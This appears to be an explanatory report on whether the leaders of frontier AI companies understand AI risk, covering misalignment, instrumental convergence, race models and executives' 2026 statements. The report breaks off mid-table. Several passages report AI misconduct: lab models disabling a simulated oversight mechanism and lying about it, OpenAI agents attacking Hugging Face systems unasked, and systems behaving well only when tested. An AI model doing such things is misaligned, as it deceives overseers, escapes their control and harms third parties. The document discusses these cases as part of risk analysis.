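# Do the people who build and run advanced AI understand its dangers, and should that decide who may work on it?

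## What would it mean for an AI project to understand the dangers?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A single general-purpose model can write text, program, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies do most frontier AI work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese firms. Developers are the people and organisations that design and train a model. Operators run an AI system or put it to use. An operator may be a team inside the company that built the model, or a bank that has never trained one.

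Developers set up a training process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model does well on its training tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. A person can therefore be good at building such a system without knowing how it could go badly wrong.

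### Misalignment, misuse and theft

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen when developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. It can also happen when a model learns the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

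The serious worry is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that misalignment does not automatically lead to loss of control, because sufficient safeguards might keep even a misaligned system in check. They apply the term to any system that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer, while Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Two people who disagree about how likely loss of control is may therefore be picturing different events.

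The usual argument that misalignment could end in loss of control is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Conitzer (2026) quotes it in full in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Suppose a machine's only job is to fetch the coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives, so a machine intelligent enough to work this out has a reason to disable its off switch. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose job is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

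The example doesn't depend on a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows this with a small mathematical model of a robot and a human who can switch it off. A robot that treats its objective as certain has an incentive to disable the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. That incentive can disappear if the robot is uncertain what its objective is worth, because the human's decision to press the switch then gives it useful information. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) extends the reasoning to money and tools, which help with almost any goal.

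How much follows from this is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are usually combined: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. A catastrophe requires the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences do not establish it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but out of regard for other people, fairness and the law, Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. An AI system with a slightly wrong goal might likewise care about enough other things to leave humanity alone.

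Thorstad adds that the stock examples of misalignment come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand moral reasons rather well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, because it can give the right answer about a plan in conversation and still carry out something similar when it has tools and a target. Bengio and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Thorstad's main point still stands, because disabling a monitor in a test is far from taking over the world. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little about an agent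 whose final goals are unknown. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

The experiments also leave the matter open. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and does not mean that the danger is improbable. Much of the evidence came from artificial settings, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. There has since been evidence from outside the laboratory. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

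Misuse can happen without misalignment, when the system does what its user asks and the user means harm. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks among the documented cases. Biological weapons are the gravest possibility. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

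Theft matters partly because it removes safeguards of that kind. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and also has its architecture, which is harder to keep secret, can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a stolen model of that generation would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

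The methods and design ideas that make AI models better or cheaper can leak too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Between 2012 and 2023, such ideas halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. They are kept in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can accidentally give one away over lunch. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities from outside by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. US security agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

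Understanding these dangers takes different kinds of knowledge. A security engineer may know how a model's weights could be stolen but have no view on whether the model is misaligned, while an alignment researcher may know little about keeping the weights secure.

### What "awareness" can mean

When people ask whether a company's staff are aware of the dangers, they may be asking whether the staff:

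- have heard of a danger;
- can explain how it would arise;
- believe that it is likely;
- act on it when doing so costs them something, such as time, money or a job.

People can be aware of the dangers in one sense but not in another, as an invented example shows. A team wants to let an AI agent run overnight with the passwords to the company's servers. One engineer has heard of misalignment from a slide in her induction course, but she can't explain why an agent with the harmless job of tidying files might get around a monitor. A colleague can give the coffee argument in full but thinks it doesn't apply to a product like theirs. Their manager thinks it quite likely that an agent will do something of the sort before long, but approves the run anyway because a rival product comes out on Monday.

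Someone can understand an argument for AI danger and still reject it. Thorstad can explain instrumental convergence better than most people who fear it, and rejects the catastrophic version on its merits. Specialists still argue over this question, so disbelief doesn't prove ignorance. People are also often concerned without knowing the argument. In Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, more than three quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

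People can also act well without much understanding. A technician who refuses to switch off a monitor because the rules forbid it protects everyone, even if she doesn't know what the monitor is for. A good safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people put safety ahead of speed or profit, relies on a fair amount of this rule-following. It works less well when something happens that the rules don't cover, and then someone nearby has to be able to explain the danger.

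The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A questionnaire can measure what people have heard of, can explain and believe, but it is a poor guide to what they would give up, which becomes clear only when they have something to lose.

### Yudkowsky's six qualities

The fullest standard on record for an AI project that takes the danger seriously comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI alignment. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2017, when the leading AI companies were far smaller. MIRI staff tried for years to produce a revised version they were happy with, failed, and in May 2022 released the draft more or less as it stood: Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual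 work that people do. The six qualities are these:

- **Trustworthy command:** the people with legal and practical control of the project are fit to hold it.
- **Research closure:** the project can keep its discoveries to itself, so that others do not catch up by reading about them.
- **Strong operational security:** outsiders, including foreign intelligence services, cannot steal the code.
- **Common good commitment:** leaders and staff are credibly working for the benefit of everyone, now and in the long run.
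- **Alignment mindset:** the project expects that making AI safe will be very hard and dangerous, and has the skill to act on that expectation.
- **Requisite resource levels:** the project has enough computing power, talent and unpublished ideas to stay a year or more ahead of less careful rivals.

Yudkowsky grades performance on each from "token" through "improving" to "adequate". The token level of trustworthy command requires only that the people in power don't oppose the very idea of aligning AI or want to put an AGI in every household. At the adequate level, the project has a board that is fully aware of the danger. This requires understanding from people who may never read code but who can dismiss the chief executive or stop a launch.

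For alignment mindset, Yudkowsky places a project at the token level when some of its leaders vaguely grasp that an AI system will not automatically do what the boss wants, and have hired a few people to work on the problem. At the improving level, the safety team produces technical work that is neither obvious nor wrong, and the leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort. At the adequate level, everyone in the organisation expects alignment to be extremely hard and dangerous. The technical lead understands the problem deeply enough to invent new safety measures, and has the standing to get them carried out however much they set back the rest of the project.

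Operational security begins with keeping strangers out of the building. An improving project encrypts its work and has staff sign confidentiality agreements. In an adequate one, even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed. The code runs on machines with no connection to outside networks, guards watch the server room, and every project member goes through screening like that for a government security clearance. Some of this seems less unusual now than it did in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard personnel vetting, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel in the highest of their five security levels. They warn that such measures would probably change how a company works, and that some may be impossible without government help.

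Clearance-style screening and alignment mindset are separate items on the list. Screening, however thorough, checks whether someone might leak, sell or be careless with secrets, not whether they understand the danger. A loyal and discreet engineer who thinks alignment is a non-problem would easily pass, and so would a board member who had never heard of instrumental convergence.

In 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions in its own, very similar summary, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. How serious a failing that is depends on how hard alignment is, and Yudkowsky is at the pessimistic end of the field. His later essay *AGI Ruin* describes the basic challenge as getting any significant chance that anyone survives. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends a similar outlook but concedes that Paul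 Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, and the staff of the major AI companies do not share it.

If those critics are right that developers can find and fix alignment problems as they go, parts of the list look excessive and some look harmful. Research closure would keep outside scientists from checking a company's safety work. A staff who all expect disaster might also be worse at noticing evidence against it. Even people close to MIRI's way of thinking dispute details. An adequate project in Yudkowsky's sense aims for the least capable AGI that will do the job, on the theory that a limited task is easier to make safe. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted a related claim in the comments. Kosoy argued that "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" sounds simple, but the words "undesirable side effects" hide a lot of complexity, and it might be easier to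 have an AI system work out what people want in general. Yudkowsky replied that this would be much harder.

Yudkowsky also did not think that meeting the standard would be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he forecast that a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building a lethal AGI within months or a couple of years. The list is still useful to a reader who rejects that forecast, because it describes what understanding would look like in a board, a technical lead and an ordinary member of staff. It is much less useful for finding out whether a particular person has that understanding. Yudkowsky describes levels of alignment mindset but provides no test comparable to a clearance investigator checking records and calling references.

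## Does it matter whether the people in charge understand the danger?

Yudkowsky's list assumes that a project will behave better if its leaders understand the danger. Safety takes money, computing power and time, and somebody at the top has to agree to spend them. A chief executive who sees no danger has no reason to do more for safety than customers and courts demand, and even less reason to stop a project that is going well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that AI's risks have no fixed size, and that much depends on what developers and the societies around them choose to do. One such choice is whether to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote more bluntly that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness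 of the stakes" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The opposing view is that competition decides what companies do, so informed leaders in a race act much like uninformed ones. A company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and staff, and the world gains little because its rivals carry on. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the underlying logic, which it sets out as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

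### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model that can test both views. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's precautions matter to the outcome. The model uses four quantities:

- **Capability (c)** is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions, given its talent, money and other resources.
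- **The safety level (s)** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety.
- **The lead (D)** is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team dislikes a rival's win. At 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

This description of capability follows *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model.

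Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Every team knows all this. A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, since it would win however much its precautions slowed it down.

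Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leading team chooses a safety level s. The trailing team can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. It can also overtake, but because it is behind by D, it has to cut its own safety to just under s − D. Winning at that level is worth about s − D. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

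The leading team takes precautions only up to s = D/e, because anything more would tempt its rival to overtake it with a less safe system. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the case where all capabilities are public.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. For the trailing team, losing is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and winning is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, losing would be worth 0.25 and winning almost 0.3, so the trailing team would lower its own safety to get ahead.

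People who think incentives decide the outcome can point to this result. Both teams understand the danger perfectly, and either alone would be completely safe, but between them they produce a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider teams that fail to see the danger. This report adds two cases as an illustration, with the same lead and enmity. If the trailing team sees no danger, it takes no safety precautions, and its score equals its capability. The leader still wants to win, because disaster is certain if the careless team wins. But to win, the leader can set its safety level no higher than s = 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. An informed trailing team, by contrast, would rather lose to a leader at s = 0.4 than win with a safety level below 0.2.

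If the leading team sees no danger, it takes no precautions, no other team can catch it, and disaster is certain. Disaster would be certain even if it had no rivals. So in this model, the winner's understanding is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it, and how much it helps depends on the size of the lead and the enmity between teams. The table shows results for other values.

| Lead D | Enmity e | Disaster if both teams are informed | Disaster if the trailing team sees no danger | Disaster if the leader sees no danger |
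|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 100% |

When the teams are level, disaster is certain whether or not they understand the danger. With a comfortable lead or low enmity, the risk depends entirely on whether they understand it. The bottom row supports the incentives view most clearly. At maximum enmity, an informed rival puts as much pressure on the leader as a careless one, because it thinks it has nothing to lose.

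Enmity that strong is plausible between countries. Axios quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who ruled out a pause in September 2026 because if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Enmity also depends partly on what people believe a rival would do with the technology, and beliefs can change. The incentives in the model are therefore not entirely separate from what the people in charge understand.

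Armstrong and colleagues found that information about who is ahead increases the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and 67% when both teams know both. This finding doesn't show whether the teams would be better off not knowing that AI is dangerous, because they already know that in every version of the model.

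### What the model leaves out

The model has no government and no agreements between teams. Teams choose their safety levels once, and the first AI decides the outcome, so nobody can learn from a small accident. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would be unsure of each other's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust step by step. They also suggest that friendlier teams might agree to avoid the dangerous outcome.

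Later models fill some of these gaps. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which safe teams accept a lower payoff and move more slowly. The aim is to identify when unsafe development is likely and when it is disruptive. In the baseline model, only the unsafe team bears the risk, which fits a faulty product better than a catastrophe that affects everyone.

Firms in a real race can also see what their rivals are doing and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. If it is high,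 racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, meaning that the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for the threshold, or its rival, to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is more encouraging than *Racing to the Precipice*, because its firms care only about profit and still hold back when the danger is great enough. But these firms know how great the danger is. A firm that wrongly thought the risk was low would presumably race, so understanding matters a good deal in this model. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival can react. This seems to be the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, probably because teams in their older model can't respond to each other.

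The same three zones appear in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In its simplest version, each of two sides is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe sides earn 59 each, but a safe side facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unsafe when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51%, and for both to be safe when it is above about 92%. Between those figures, either outcome can persist. The exact numbers depend on the payoffs the researchers chose, but they show how a leader could believe in a 25% chance of disaster, which most people would find horrifying, and race anyway.

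Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the strongest quantitative case for the incentives view. In the paper's model, three AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making more capable models as they move from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. All three know the danger throughout, but each counts only its own share of the losses. If they race, they reach that level in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power may go into capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance only to 53.6% if they kept racing.

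If that is roughly right, a leader who understands the danger and funds safety research generously, but keeps up with competitors, achieves much less than a rule about speed would. One company slowing down alone also achieves little, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The numbers need some caution, however, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculates how intense the competition must be to make companies race that fast. Since the racing is an input to the model, the results are not evidence that informed leaders would race.

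*Against racing to AGI* disputes the claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing exaggerate the prize and overlook that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. A leader who took both points seriously would see less to gain from speed. The pressure to race may therefore come partly from leaders misunderstanding their incentives, in which case better understanding would help.

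### What informed leaders did in 2026

Events that year were something like a test, because several industry leaders said publicly that AI development was moving too fast. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact calling for safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

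In the same week, Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus for a stock market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the prospectus also laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. This would not surprise anyone who believes that incentives determine what companies do. Amodei did call the accord only "a start".

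Anthropic's own decisions are mixed evidence. In late February it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But in November it delayed training a model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), puts the delay at six weeks or more. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

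A leader who saw no danger probably wouldn't have done that. Amodei also called six weeks very substantial, given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts roughly this from an informed leader, who would spend some time on safety but no more than the lead allows. The loosening in February fits too. Anthropic's leaders had been warning about catastrophic risks for years by then, so it can't have come from ignorance.

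How much the delay achieves depends on how much time safety needs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. No company or country has a lead that long, so Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary. Lifland also quotes a promise that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Keeping that promise would be a much harder test of Amodei's understanding than a six-week delay.

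Leaders who understand the danger can also try to change the incentives for everyone in the race. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development across the whole field, and people who see no danger would have no reason to sign it. But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator quoted by Axios, accused tech companies of a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits.

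### Did worry about AI help to start the race?

Understanding the danger may have done harm by helping to create the race to build advanced AI. Musk had often voiced great worry about advanced AI before co-founding OpenAI with Altman and others. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes an account in which Musk reasoned that if someone was going to build AGI anyway, he might as well try to be first. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary. In 2021 a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which has presented itself as the more responsible and safety-minded company, as Fortune (2026) recounts. The two companies now compete intensely.

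People worried about AI risk before the AI companies existed. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* gives a timeline of people who were working on the problem before Anthropic was founded. One reader replied that the chief executives obviously did not invent the risk but might still be using it for publicity. The objection about the race doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, though. It is stronger if the founders were sincere, because then real fear of a bad outcome brought more competitors into the field.

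The worked example shows how that could do harm. Two informed teams, 0.2 apart with enmity of 0.5, run a 60% risk. If a third team, equally informed and well-meaning, joins halfway between them, the leader's margin shrinks to 0.1 and it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. The risk rises to 80%, even though no team is careless.

The usual reply is that others would have built advanced AI anyway, and that careful builders at the frontier are better than careless ones. The model also supports this, under different conditions. If every existing team in the model sees no danger, disaster is certain, and a careful newcomer that gets 0.2 ahead of them lowers the risk to 80%. So the case for founding a careful company is good when the others are careless and the newcomer can take the lead, but poor when the others are already fairly careful and the newcomer mostly adds pressure.

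Amodei's defence of Anthropic relies on influence, which the model leaves out. The idea, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes an example from hiring. When recruits say they joined because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, other companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

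Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, likes this but doubts that it justifies the whole strategy. Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that pushes its rivals to go faster. A company could also set an example from second place. The trade-off looks worse still if even the best current practices are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are.

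The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google or a Chinese company would have reached today's models only a little later, then the worried founders sped up AI only slightly and may have made its development more careful. But if these models arrived several years sooner because of them, alignment researchers lost time they needed.

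## Do the leaders of AI companies appreciate the risk?

Some founders of today's leading AI companies warned of catastrophe before they had those companies to promote. In 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman told an audience that AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. Amodei writes that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, and that the lack of easy answers made him wonder whether to work in the field.

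On May 30, 2023, both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, also signed, as did hundreds of scientists. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, did not. The statement included no probability and proposed no specific action, so people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it.

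### What the heads of the main projects say

Altman has since become more specific. On September 14, 2026, he named two ways AI progress could go "very badly" (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026). They were losing control of alignment and letting power become too concentrated (Revell, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, 2026). A day later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

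On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limits could rise over time, but companies would need safeguards in place before each increase. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also call it imperative in the OpenAI post to keep building smarter AI.

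Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting one now. The first is that AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

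Amodei still opposes a pause. In his November essay, he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are so large. He also believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, and wants companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Neither man denies the danger, but they disagree about how hard it will be to remove.

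In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Three weeks later he stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind in a reshuffle that followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He now chairs the lab and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes his view that AGI is "close at hand".

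On October 14 he called recent hacks by AI agents opening salvos and warned of critical disruptions unless security improves (*Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*, The News International, 2026). He also asked for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities (*AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, The Irish Times, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, has a much lower public profile on these questions. A company's best-known statements about risk may therefore come from someone who no longer makes its daily decisions.

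In 2014 Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon." In February 2025, on Joe Rogan's podcast, he put the chance of annihilation at 20%. That July, at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Zuckerberg has moved the other way, from scorn towards caution. In 2017 he called people who spread doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Most of the letter is about how useful such a system could be to its owner.

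Leaders in China and Europe tend to talk less about extinction. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, seldom speaks in public. Chen Deli, a senior researcher there, told a conference in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because of lost jobs. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence, which he presented as an opportunity. Their silence about extinction is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024, and Chinese executives may have political reasons for not speculating about disaster. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, was more direct and told The Times of London in June 2025 that the greater risk was people becoming too lazy to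 think for themselves.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Yann LeCun is the most eminent sceptic of the risk. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both fear an AI catastrophe. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start a company in Paris.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans want power and survival because evolution favoured ancestors who wanted them, they wrote, but an AI system will have no such drives unless somebody builds them in. The standard reply is that a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off even without a drive to survive, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In a Facebook debate with Stuart Russell the same year, LeCun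 answered that a designer who saw the robot behave badly would add a term to its objective to stop it, and that only an incompetent designer would leave no way to do so. So the two sides largely disagree about whether developers will notice bad behaviour in time and whether the correction will work. LeCun's answer is good for a robot that visibly misbehaves, for example by knocking people over, but weaker for a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

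LeCun has also argued that the worry is premature. In 2024 he compared it to demanding, in 1925, rules for aircraft that would carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made jets safe by building and refining them over decades, which nobody could have done before jets existed. He first wanted to see at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. His argument about timing has held up poorly. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. His argument about refinement still applies wherever early failures are small enough to learn from.

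Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang wanted developers to work in the open, where others can check them, rather than work in secret and assure the public that their work is safe. In January 2026, he said on the podcast *No Priors* that stories about the end of the world scare people away from investing in work that would make AI safer and more useful.

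Openness lets outsiders find faults, but it also makes safeguards easier to remove. The investment argument depends on where the money goes, and in Gan's model extra safety spending achieved far less than slowing down. Huang also has an obvious interest in nobody slowing down, and LeCun's company is developing an alternative to the language models he criticises. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but people who trust Amodei's warnings less because of his commercial interests should treat Huang's and LeCun's claims the same way.

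### Counting the projects

Quotations from a dozen famous people can't show how common concern is across the field. The only systematic count comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank that twice tried to list every project in the world working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from searching in more places, including Crunchbase (a database of start-ups) and GitHub (where programmers share code).

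The researchers read what each project had published about itself, along with press articles and scholarly papers, and assigned it to one of four classes:

- **Active:** the project has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- **Moderate:** it acknowledges the safety issues but has no dedicated efforts to address them.
- **Dismissive:** it argues that the concerns are incorrect or misguided.
- **Unspecified:** the available sources don't allow a judgement.

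| Engagement on safety | 2017, original list | 2017, with projects found later | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
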